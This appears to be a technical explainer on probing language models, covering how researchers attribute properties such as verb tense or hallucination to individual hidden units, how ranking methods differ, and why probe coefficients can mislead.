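# Which hidden units encode a property? Attributing learned representations to single dimensions by probing

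## What it means to say that a hidden unit encodes a property

A neural network that handles language turns each word into a list of numbers, and each layer turns that list into a new one until the last layer produces an output. Engineers don't choose what each number represents, so researchers have to find out after training. One common method is probing. The researcher picks a property that people can label, such as the tense of a verb or whether an answer is false, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from the network's internal numbers. Many studies then name the particular positions in the list, the hidden units, that encode the property. Saying that a unit "encodes" a property can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

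### Reading tense from 768 numbers

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a common test case. Each layer of its base version gives every word a vector of 768 numbers, which is the word's representation at that layer. Each coordinate of the vector is a dimension. The vector depends on the sentence as well as the word, so "read" gets different numbers in "I read it yesterday" and "I read every day".

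To look for tense, a researcher runs annotated sentences through BERT and stores the vector of every verb together with its label, past or present. BERT itself stays frozen. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which computes

P(past) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

Here h₁ to h₇₆₈ are the numbers BERT computes for the verb. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels. If the weight on a dimension, called its coefficient, is positive, a higher value on that dimension raises the predicted probability of "past". If the coefficient is near zero, the dimension hardly affects the prediction.

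A ranking orders all 768 dimensions by their supposed importance for tense. The simplest method sorts them by the absolute size of their coefficients; others use different scores. The first n dimensions of a ranking are its top-n set. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that 768 dimensions have 768! possible orderings, and that finding even the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method always works. Practical rankings are therefore approximations.

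A small set of dimensions can still carry a good deal of information about a property. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) plotted English verbs by two dimensions from the final layer of multilingual BERT, and the past and present forms largely fell into separate clouds. They chose the two dimensions with a probe that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each tense, so the choice did not rely on coefficients. Across 36 languages and a range of grammatical attributes, about 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough on average to recover a reasonable amount of the information, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

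### Two meanings of "neuron"

Most of this literature calls hidden units neurons, but the definition of a neuron varies between papers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) defines a neuron as one dimension of a representation, even when the representation is the output of a whole transformer block. The paper pools the embedding layer and the twelve layers above it, so its BERT has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022) uses a broader definition that counts any single output dimension of any component, including the 64 from each attention head.

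Other studies use hidden units to mean the units inside a feedforward block. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of BERT and most current language models, has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feedforward block, which works on each word's vector separately. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the original length. The intermediate values are the feedforward units. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" in this sense when it reports units associated with hallucination. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 such units each, or 348,160 in all (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*).

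An active feedforward unit adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output, generally changing many coordinates at once. Each coordinate of the output vector is a sum of contributions from attention, thousands of feedforward units and the layers below. Finding tense in a few output coordinates therefore doesn't show that a few feedforward units encode it, or the reverse. A method that picks ten units out of 348,160 also has far more chances to pick one that matches the property by chance than a method that picks ten out of 768. Researchers also disagree about whether single units of either kind are the right thing to study. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports, in its 2023 case studies, both units with one clear meaning and features that share overlapping sets of units.

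### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a study concludes that a set of dimensions, S, encodes tense, and A(S) is the accuracy of a probe given only those dimensions. The conclusion can mean any of the following.

- *Prediction.* A probe can predict tense from the whole representation: A(all 768) is well above guessing.
- *Sufficiency.* A small set is enough: A(S) comes close to A(all 768).
- *Exclusivity.* These dimensions carry tense and no others do: a probe that sees everything outside S is reduced to guessing.
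- *Use.* The network itself draws on S: changing those dimensions while the network runs changes the tense of its output, and little else.

One set of experiments bears on the first three. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had a language model write 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in tense ("The river flows swiftly", "The river flowed swiftly"). They averaged BERT's last-layer vectors over each sentence, so the resulting 768 dimensions describe the whole sentence rather than a single verb. A logistic regression on all 768 dimensions told present from past with 99.75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that the dimensions together predict tense, at least for sentences of this kind. They then ranked the dimensions and added them to a new probe one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked.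 The top eleven reached 95% of the full accuracy, which is good evidence of sufficiency.

The evidence for exclusivity is weaker. As a control, Karwa and Singh also ranked dimensions on pairs of unrelated sentences. Nothing consistent distinguishes the first sentence of such a pair from the second, and even a probe on all 768 dimensions was only 52% accurate, so the top dimensions in that ranking are close to an arbitrary selection. None of its top ten are among the top ten for tense. Yet a tense probe trained on the top 25 control dimensions was 91.5% accurate, and no set taken from another property's ranking did better. The tense ranking is still informative, since a probe on its bottom 100 dimensions was 46% accurate, no better than guessing. But a good deal of information about tense evidently lies outside the eleven dimensions.

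A dimension can be sufficient without being exclusive because dimensions can carry overlapping information. If two dimensions both have high values for past-tense verbs and low values for present-tense ones, either is sufficient for a probe to predict tense well, so neither is exclusive. Which of them appears on a published list may depend on small details of the training data or the probe.

A probe can score highly simply because the labels are unbalanced. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got slightly over 65% for Latin, but always answering with the most common label also gives 65%. A probe can also score highly by memorising words. "Was" is always past, so a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly without learning anything general about tense. Researchers check for memorisation with selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on random labels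 assigned to word types. A probe that learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones is probably memorising.

Saying that a network uses a property is a different claim from saying that its units encode it, because a probe is separate from the network. A researcher can train a probe on BERT's vectors without learning whether BERT's later layers use the dimensions the probe relies on. Antverg and Belinkov call this the difference between encoded and used information, and they test it by intervention. If the model uses a set of dimensions for tense, altering them should turn "sleeps" into "slept", not into "sleep" or an unrelated word. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, they took the 60 dimensions that a linear probe ranked highest for English tense and shifted them towards the opposite tense. In 51% of cases, the model's predicted word then changed tense but kept its dictionary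 form. Probe accuracy alone could not have shown this effect. The result does not show that the model relies only on these dimensions, since it may also use others for tense.

Recent work makes the same distinctions in different terms. Cavus and colleagues separate "detection" from "localization", and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) treats successful decoding as insufficient evidence that a model uses what the probe decodes.

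### Focal and dispersed encoding

An encoding is focal if a few dimensions hold most of what a probe can read about a property, and dispersed if the probe needs many. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took the contrast from cognitive neuroscience, where researchers ask whether a mental process occurs in one spot in the brain or across a wide area. They compared BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and found that fastText was more focal. Two fastText dimensions removed, on average, at least 31% of the uncertainty about a grammatical attribute, roughly twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to about five percentage points.

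The number of dimensions a probe relies on varies by property as well as by model. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, counted how many hidden-state dimensions in translation and language models made up a quarter of a probe's total coefficient weight for a given label. It took a couple for months of the year and several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are classes that keep gaining new members. Durrani and colleagues saw a similar pattern across tasks. A probe using 400 of BERT's 9,984 dimensions could label parts of speech about as well as one using all of them, while a more demanding syntactic labelling task took 1,500.

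These counts measure how many dimensions a probe needs, which can differ widely from how many carry information about the property. When Dalvi and colleagues retrained their English part-of-speech probe on only the top-ranked tenth of a translation model's dimensions, it reached 89.1% accuracy, against 93.5% with all of them. On the bottom tenth it still reached 80.6%. Part of speech therefore looks fairly concentrated if we count the dimensions the probe needs, even though information about it is spread across the network.

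### Why people want answers about single units

Much of the interest is practical, and the applications do not all need the same claim to be true.

Auditing has the weakest requirement. Gao and colleagues hope that unit-level analysis will help predict when a model is prone to hallucinate, and a unit used for this only has to predict accurately, even if a hundred others would work as well. Pruning, which removes units to make a model smaller or faster, requires the remaining units to be sufficient for the task. Sajjad and colleagues describe work that kept under 10% of a transformer's units as input features for several tasks and retained more than 97% of the performance.

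Debiasing by deletion is much more demanding. Dalvi and colleagues suggested finding the units responsible for sensitive attributes such as gender or race to mitigate bias. If the deleted units are sufficient for gender but not exclusive, later layers can still read gender from the remaining units, and the deletion may accomplish little. Editing and steering require that the model use the units. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues includes successful examples from other researchers, who switched a translation system's output from present to past tense by altering a few units, and updated or erased single facts through feedforward units.

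### Where the practice came from

People studied single dimensions of language models before anyone ranked them systematically. For instance, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measured how much deleting individual word-vector dimensions hurt performance on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. A result from the following year made the idea famous.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates an internal state as it goes, only to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a logistic regression on its 4,096-unit state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero, and found that one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit classified film reviews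 with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They inferred from the small gap that this unit held almost all the sentiment information the network kept. Holding the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote new reviews made them mostly favourable or unfavourable.

The sentiment unit is sufficient to classify reviews, but it is not the only unit that encodes sentiment. In a 2019 reply, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the film reviews fell from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on a second dataset of shorter reviews it rose very slightly. They also drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and classifiers trained on these draws usually beat the sentiment unit alone. The unit is still remarkable, since it takes about a hundred ordinary units to match it, and the generation experiment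 still shows that the network uses it. A later paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, studies a range of models and locates sentiment in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many dimensions, rather than in a single unit.

Systematic rankings of units followed between 2018 and 2020. Dalvi and colleagues generalized the inspection of probe coefficients into a procedure for ranking every dimension for any labelled property. One of their highest-ranked units took large positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and large negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". Durrani and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT and three other pretrained models, while Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed instead choosing dimensions by how well they predict the property together.

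### What kinds of evidence bear on which claim

Researchers now support or challenge such rankings in five main ways. One uses the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis might be, for example, that a dimension has the same distribution for past and present verbs.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can reach |
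|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of coefficients | Work out when a large coefficient singles out a dimension and when another could replace it | Prediction, through the probe's accuracy; a coefficient alone only nominates a candidate |
| Significance tests | Compare each dimension's values across labels and compute a p-value | Prediction, for one dimension at a time |
| Accuracy of the top-n set | Train a probe on the first n dimensions, and ideally another on the rest | Sufficiency; exclusivity only if the probe on the rest fails |
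| Agreement | Repeat the ranking with other methods, datasets, languages or models | Evidence against exclusivity where equally good lists differ; weak support for it where they match |
| Intervention | Change the chosen dimensions in the running network, and others for comparison | Use |

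## How probes rank dimensions

The ranking method affects which dimensions rank highest. Some methods sort dimensions by their coefficients in one trained probe. Others add dimensions one at a time, according to how much each improves the probe's predictions. The simplest method compares averages without training a probe.

### Sorting coefficients: Linguistic Correlation Analysis

Dalvi and colleagues call their method Linguistic Correlation Analysis. The probe is a logistic regression with a separate row of coefficients for each label. For a word with vector h, the probability of label l is

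P(l | h) = exp(θ_l · h) / Σ_l′ exp(θ_l′ · h)

where θ_l · h is the weighted sum of the dimensions, with the coefficients for label l as weights. Training minimises

−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The λ₁ term is the L1 penalty, which pushes many coefficients to zero. The λ₂ term is the L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated dimensions. Dalvi and colleagues combined the two penalties, a method called the elastic net, because they expected networks to contain both single specialised units and groups of units that encode a property together.

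The researcher has to choose the penalty strengths λ₁ and λ₂, which directly affect the ranking. On English part-of-speech tagging, Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each. Accuracy was 94.01% without penalties and 93.40% with both strengths set to 0.00001, the value they used from then on. The L1 penalty lowers accuracy much more than the L2 penalty does. At a strength of 0.01, L1 on its own cut accuracy to 47.73%, while L2 cut it only to 91.28%.

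Durrani and colleagues found choosing the penalties by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so they automated it. They gave each pair of penalties the score

S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_λ)

A_top is the probe's accuracy when all dimensions except the top-ranked 20% are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the lowest-ranked 20%. A_none is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_λ that of the penalised probe. The search therefore favours penalties that produce a wide gap between A_top and A_bottom without lowering accuracy much. Because the penalties are chosen partly to produce this gap, a wide gap is weaker evidence for the ranking than it looks.

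For a single label, the ranking is the dimensions sorted by absolute coefficient, largest first. To choose the salient ones, Dalvi and colleagues go down the list until the selected dimensions account for a fixed share, such as 25%, of the label's total weight mass (the sum of its absolute coefficients).

A task like part-of-speech tagging has many labels, so it produces many lists, which a further algorithm merges. The algorithm starts with a very small share of the weight mass and adds every label's salient dimensions at that share to the ranking. It then raises the share step by step to 100%, appending any new dimensions each time. Here is an invented example with three labels and five dimensions.

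| Label | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Weight mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 4.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.0 |
| Verb | −1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −6.5 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjective | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

With steps of one percentage point, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. At 1%, each label contributes the dimension with its largest coefficient. That is dimension 1 for nouns, 4 for verbs and 5 for adjectives, and all three enter the ranking together.
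2. At 46%, nouns need a mass of 4.6. Dimension 1 supplies only 4.5, so dimension 2 enters.
3. At 56%, adjectives need a second dimension. It is dimension 4, which is already in the ranking.
4. At 66%, verbs need a mass of 6.6. Dimension 4 supplies only 6.5, so dimension 3 enters and the ranking is complete.

The result is {1, 4, 5}, then 2, then 3. The published algorithm has no rule for ordering dimensions that enter at the same step, so the top-1 and top-2 sets are undefined here.

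Dimension 5 is in the first group although its largest coefficient is only 1.1, because the algorithm measures each label against its own weight mass. Antverg and Belinkov object that the merging gives every label the same number of places, however many dimensions matter for it. This is not quite true of the algorithm as printed, which gives every label a place at the first step but lets a label with concentrated weight reach each share with fewer dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov instead average each dimension's absolute coefficients over all labels and sort by the average, which gave better results in their early experiments. In the example the averages are 1.90, 1.13, 1.20, 2.47 and 0.63, which gives the order 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 and moves dimension 5 from the first group to last place. Which order is better depends on the purpose, since someone interested in adjectives would want dimension 5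 near the top.

Durrani and colleagues also added a procedure for deciding how many of the top-ranked dimensions to keep. They train a probe on all dimensions, then retrain it on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy is within half a percentage point of the full probe's. Their figure of 400 BERT dimensions for part-of-speech tagging comes from this procedure.

The method takes little compute, since it needs one probe for each pair of penalties and one for each step of the cut-off. Its main assumption is that a dimension with a large coefficient is important. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues doubt this, because coefficients also depend on collinearity, on each dimension's variance and on the penalties.

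### Searching for the best subset: the Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ask which k dimensions predict the property best when the probe has nothing else to go on. Write C for a set of dimensions and h_C for the part of the vector that contains only those dimensions. They want the set of at most k dimensions that maximises

Σₙ log p(vₙ | h_C,ₙ)

where vₙ is the correct value for word n, for example "past", and the sum runs over words held out from training. This quantity, the held-out log-likelihood, is high when the probe gives the correct values high probabilities, and a confident mistake lowers it sharply.

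Finding the best set of dimensions is NP-hard in general. The value of a dimension depends on what else is in the set, so scoring dimensions separately and sorting them can miss useful combinations. For example, suppose two dimensions are always close to +1 or −1, and a verb is past tense exactly when they have the same sign. Either dimension alone can be useless for predicting tense, yet the two together determine it. A researcher may have to try every combination to be certain of not missing any like this. BERT's 768 dimensions form 294,528 pairs, about 75 million triples and roughly 10⁷⁹ sets of fifty.

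The usual compromise is greedy selection. The researcher starts with the single best dimension, then repeatedly adds the one that helps most alongside those already chosen. The order of selection is the ranking. Greedy selection can miss the same-sign pair, since neither dimension looks useful until the other is in the set. It is also slow with most probes, because every candidate set needs a newly trained probe. Choosing the first dimension takes 768 probes, the second 767, and the first fifty 37,175 in total.

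Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by using a different kind of probe. For each value v of the property, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the vectors of words with that value:

p(h | v) = N(h; μ_v, Σ_v)

The vector μ_v holds the mean of every dimension, and the covariance matrix Σ_v describes how the dimensions vary together. Bayes' rule turns these into a prediction:

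p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ_v′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

where p(v) is how common the value is. The useful fact is that any part of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian, and its parameters are the matching parts of the full ones. To test dimensions 12 and 407 as predictors of tense, the researcher takes two entries from each mean vector and a 2 × 2 block from each covariance matrix. No further training is necessary. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its coefficient for dimension 12 would generally be different if dimension 407 were absent.

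A full covariance matrix for 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, and some values of a property have fewer example words than dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated directly from so few words is singular. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues combine the data with a prior that pulls the estimate towards a matrix in which the dimensions are uncorrelated, and use the most probable parameters given both.

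They fit the Gaussians on training data, choose dimensions on validation data and report results on test data. They always select fifty dimensions, even if the log-likelihood starts to fall earlier, because adding a dimension can improve accuracy while making some of the remaining errors more confident.

The method assumes that the vectors for each value are roughly Gaussian, which is not always true. In fastText's vectors for Portuguese, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two dimensions that are informative about grammatical number but clearly not Gaussian together. The Gaussian probe did not rank this pair highly, and they found it only by using a different distribution. A dimension can therefore rank low because a Gaussian fits it poorly, even if it carries plenty of information. However, the Gaussian probe can draw curved boundaries between values, which a linear probe cannot, so it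 could learn the same-sign rule if given both dimensions.

### Training on random subsets: the latent-variable probe

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, keep greedy selection but drop the Gaussian assumption. Their probe is usually linear but can be a neural network. An ordinary linear probe trained on all 768 dimensions tends to do badly when most of them are missing, so they train theirs on incomplete vectors. At each training step they draw a few random sets of dimensions, zero out the dimensions outside each set, and adjust the coefficients to predict the label from those that remain. The same coefficients then work reasonably well for any set, so greedy selection can use them without retraining.

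Formally, the set C is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that is part of the model but not observed in the data. The probability of a value v is an average over all possible sets:

p_θ(v | h) = Σ_C p_θ(v | C, h) p(C)

There are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible sets, and Stańczak and colleagues treat them all as equally likely in advance. Since nobody can compute a sum that long, they maximise a lower bound instead:

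log p_θ(v | h) ≥ E_q[log p_θ(v, C | h)] + H(q)

Here q is a second distribution over sets, adjusted during training. E_q is an average over sets drawn from q, and five draws are enough to estimate it. H(q) is the entropy of q, which is larger when q spreads its probability over many sets.

Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of q, the distribution over sets of dimensions. In Poisson sampling, each dimension d has a positive weight w_d and enters the set with probability w_d / (1 + w_d), independently of the others. The resulting sets are similar in size. If every weight is 1, for example, nearly all of them contain between 340 and 430 dimensions, so the probe is almost never trained on small sets. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size, with every size equally likely, and then a set of that size. This trains the probe on small sets more often but takes more computation, and they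 recommend Poisson sampling for large experiments.

Stańczak and colleagues rank dimensions by greedy selection on held-out data, as with the Gaussian probe. They do not rank them by the weights w_d, although these look like a ranking.

Sharing one set of coefficients among all subsets lowers a probe's performance. For six combinations of language and attribute, Stańczak and colleagues also retrained a probe for every set they tested. On random sets of 50 dimensions, the retrained probes removed 36% of the uncertainty about the attribute on average, while the shared probe with conditional Poisson sampling removed 21%. With 500 dimensions, they removed 79% and 77%. The approximation is therefore worst for small sets, which matter most for a ranking. But retraining took several hours for English number alone, while the Gaussian and plain Poisson probes took minutes or less.

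Two papers use the name "Linear" for different rankings. Stańczak and colleagues compare their probe with one they call Linear and credit to Dalvi and colleagues. They use Dalvi and colleagues' elastic-net probe but choose its dimensions by greedy selection instead of sorting coefficients. Antverg and Belinkov use the name for a ranking by average absolute coefficient.

### Comparing averages: Probeless

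Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that involves no probe, which they call Probeless. For each label z, they compute q(z), the average vector of all words with that label. The scores of all dimensions are then

r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over pairs of labels and the absolute value applies to each dimension separately. The dimension with the highest score comes first. For tense with two values, this is just the distance between the average for past verbs and the average for present verbs. With three labels, the score is proportional to the distance between the highest and lowest averages, wherever the middle one falls.

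Probeless needs only one pass through the data and a sort, with no penalties to tune and no training that could fail. But its score ignores how much a dimension varies within each label. Suppose one dimension averages 0 for present verbs and 3 for past verbs, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and another averages 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Probeless ranks the first dimension higher, even though it hardly separates the tenses and the second separates them almost perfectly. The score also gives a rare label as much influence as a common one, although the rare label's average is less certain. And because Probeless scores each dimension separately, two dimensions that carry the same information can both rank near the top.

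Other scores for single dimensions avoid the problem of scale. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies one such score, average precision, to feedforward units. The researchers sort sentences by a unit's value, from highest to lowest, and measure how near the top the sentences about a given concept appear. Only the order of the sentences matters, so multiplying all of a unit's values by ten doesn't change its score. But a unit that is consistently low for the concept scores badly, even though a linear probe could use it just as well by giving it a negative coefficient.

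### Selecting first and refitting afterwards: sparse probing

Sparse probing limits a probe to at most k non-zero coefficients. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applies it to feedforward units in the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first choose k units with a selection method, then train a new logistic regression on those units alone. An L1 penalty shrinks even the coefficients it leaves non-zero, so refitting gives a better estimate of how well the chosen units together predict the property. Refitting also makes selection methods easier to compare, because they all end with the same kind of probe.

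The paper tests several ways of choosing the units.

- *Mean difference* takes the units whose averages differ most between examples with and without the property. For two labels this is the same ranking as Probeless.
- *The F-statistic* divides the variation between labels by the variation within them, so it corrects for scale.
- *Mutual information* estimates how much a unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect a unit that takes extreme values in both directions when the property is present, even if the averages are equal.
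- *L1 coefficients* come from a probe trained with an L1 penalty on many units at once, and the k largest in absolute size determine the selection.
- *Adaptive thresholding* trains an elastic-net probe, keeps the units with the largest coefficients, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller and smaller sets. It is roughly greedy selection in reverse, with several units leaving at each step.
- *Optimal sparse probing* searches for the best set of k units for a particular kind of linear classifier. Given enough time, it can prove that no other set of that size does better.

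Choosing dimensions by mean difference or the F-statistic took about 0.3 seconds in the paper's comparison, while L1 coefficients took 8 seconds, mutual information 32 and the optimal search 53. The resulting probes were about equally accurate. The researchers recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k, and the optimal search for a formal guarantee.

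To save time, the researchers first used mean difference to cut each layer to 1,024 units, or to 50 for the optimal search, which also had a one-minute limit. The optimal search can therefore find the best set only among 50 units with large mean differences, so its guarantee doesn't cover the whole layer. Similarly, mutual information can pick out a unit with equal averages only if that unit survives the first cut, which it probably won't.

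### Sparse probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply both stages of sparse probing, or just the first, to recent models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well small sets of feedforward units in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models predict the labels in 113 two-way classification tasks, from sentiment to programming language. It selects units by absolute mean difference, with k doubling from 1 to 32. The paper treats the positive and negative parts of each unit as separate features because a unit in these models can be active in either direction.

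*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses an L1 probe to select dimensions and an L2 probe for the refit. It takes these dimensions from the output vectors of the opening [CLS] token in all twelve layers of BERT, rather than from feedforward units. The paper says that the refitted probe gives unbiased estimates of accuracy. This is true only if the test examples were used neither to choose the dimensions nor to refit the probe.

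Gao and colleagues use an L1 logistic regression to look for hallucination units, but they do not feed it the units' raw values. A unit can be very active and still have little effect, if the weights that carry its value into the layer's output are small. Instead, they work out the vector that unit j alone adds to the feedforward block's output at word position t, and divide its length by the length of the whole output:

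CETT_j,t = ‖h_t^(j)‖ / ‖h_t‖

Gao and colleagues average this measure over the words that contain the answer and, separately, over the remaining words. The probe has to distinguish the answer words of hallucinated responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses. This should exclude units that are active whenever the model states a fact. Gao and colleagues keep the units with positive coefficients. They choose the strength of the penalty using the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's score on trivia questions with the selected units suppressed, so the selection already involves an intervention.

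Cavus and colleagues used the same measure with a fixed penalty and kept every unit with a non-zero coefficient, which left between two and nine of 348,160 units across two models and three datasets. On trivia questions, their method kept nine units in Gemma 3 4B, while Gao and colleagues' settings kept about 35 in the same model. The number of units kept depends partly on the penalty and on how the researchers label the responses, so it does not measure how many hallucination units the model has. An L1 probe also does not produce a full ranking, since all the other units tie at zero.

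### What each score measures

The methods can disagree even when they all work as intended. If two dimensions are near-copies of each other and both predict tense well, a method that scores each dimension alone ranks both highly. Greedy selection picks one early and may leave the other until much later, because the second adds little new information. A probe trained on all dimensions may split the weight between the two or give nearly all of it to one, depending on the regularization penalties.

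| Method | Score | What it judges | Probes to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | Absolute coefficient, merged across labels by weight mass | A dimension given all others | One per penalty setting |
| Gaussian probe | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | A dimension given those already chosen | One |
| Latent-variable probe | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | A dimension given those already chosen | One, on sampled subsets |
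| Probeless | Distance between label averages | A dimension alone | None |
| Sparse probing: mean difference, F-statistic or mutual information | The statistic itself | A dimension alone | One refit per set size |
| Sparse probing: L1 coefficients | Absolute coefficient | A dimension given all others in the probe | One, then one refit per set size |
| Sparse probing: adaptive thresholding | Absolute coefficient, recomputed each round | A dimension given those still in the set | One per round |
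| Sparse probing: optimal search | Training loss of the whole set | A set, with no score for single dimensions | One search and one refit per set size |

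## What the mathematics says about a probe's coefficients

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expected selecting dimensions by predictive performance to be more robust than sorting them by coefficient, but did not measure the difference. Small examples show how collinearity, variance and penalties can each make a coefficient misleading. Noise cancelling and the choice of axes affect both methods.

One formula covers much of this. Suppose the vectors for past and present verbs follow two multivariate Gaussians with different means and the same covariance matrix Σ. With plenty of data and no penalty, a logistic regression arrives at

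w = Σ⁻¹(μ_past − μ_present)

The bracket contains each dimension's difference of means, which Probeless uses to rank dimensions. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much each dimension varies and for how the dimensions vary together. The coefficients are guaranteed to rank dimensions in the same order as the differences of means only if the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

### Scale

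Multiplying a dimension by c doesn't change the information it carries, but it multiplies the dimension's difference of means by c and divides its coefficient in an unpenalised probe by c, leaving the probe's predictions the same. For example, if c is 10, the difference of means grows tenfold and the coefficient shrinks to a tenth.

Here are three invented dimensions, uncorrelated with each other, in a dataset with equal numbers of past and present verbs.

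| Dimension | Difference of means | Standard deviation within each tense | Coefficient | Coefficient after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 |

A and B are equally informative, since either one alone classifies 84% of verbs correctly. C alone classifies only 69% correctly, yet it has by far the largest coefficient, and B has the smallest. Probeless ranks them in the reverse order (B, A, C), which is no better justified.

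The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both methods then rank A and B equal and C last. The Gaussian probe doesn't need this step, because rescaling a dimension rescales the fitted bell curves with it and doesn't change the predictions.

Standardising matters even more when the probe has a penalty. A dimension on a small scale needs a large coefficient, and the penalty shrinks large coefficients most, so a penalised probe on raw values relies more on high-variance dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) standardise for this reason in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. But Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space*, a study of image classifiers, that researchers who use a classifier's weights to locate a concept commonly skip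 this step.

Transformers make the problem worse, because a few coordinates of their layer outputs take far larger values than the others. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews research showing that deleting these outlier dimensions noticeably lowers a model's performance on downstream tasks. A tiny raw coefficient on one of them therefore doesn't show that the model can do without it. Their size is also highly correlated with how often a token appeared in training. If the past forms in a dataset are more common words than the present forms, an outlier dimension could come first in an unstandardised Probeless ranking for tense because of word frequency alone.

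### Weights that cancel noise

A dimension can also have a large coefficient without carrying any information about the property. Let s be a signal with variance 1, such as tense, and let n be an unrelated quantity with variance 4, such as word frequency. Two dimensions contain

h₁ = s + n
h₂ = n

The best linear read-out is h₁ − h₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two dimensions tie in a ranking by absolute coefficient, even though h₂ is independent of s and can't predict tense on its own. h₂ has a large weight because subtracting it removes the noise from h₁, which alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with s. Standardising the dimensions changes the weights to 2.24 and −2, which are still nearly equal in size.

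A unit can also encode the property and still have a coefficient of zero. If h₁ = s and h₂ = s + n, the best read-out uses h₁ alone, so the coefficient of h₂ is zero although h₂ contains the signal at full strength. The sign of a coefficient can also mislead. If h₁ = 2s + n and h₂ = s + n, the exact read-out is again h₁ − h₂, so h₂ has a negative coefficient although it rises with s.

The first example comes from brain imaging, where researchers had long read classifier weights as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one channel that records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. They also give a case in which the uninformative channel gets the larger weight. Two conditions differ by 3 in the mean of channel 1 and not at all in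 channel 2, and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The formula for w above gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

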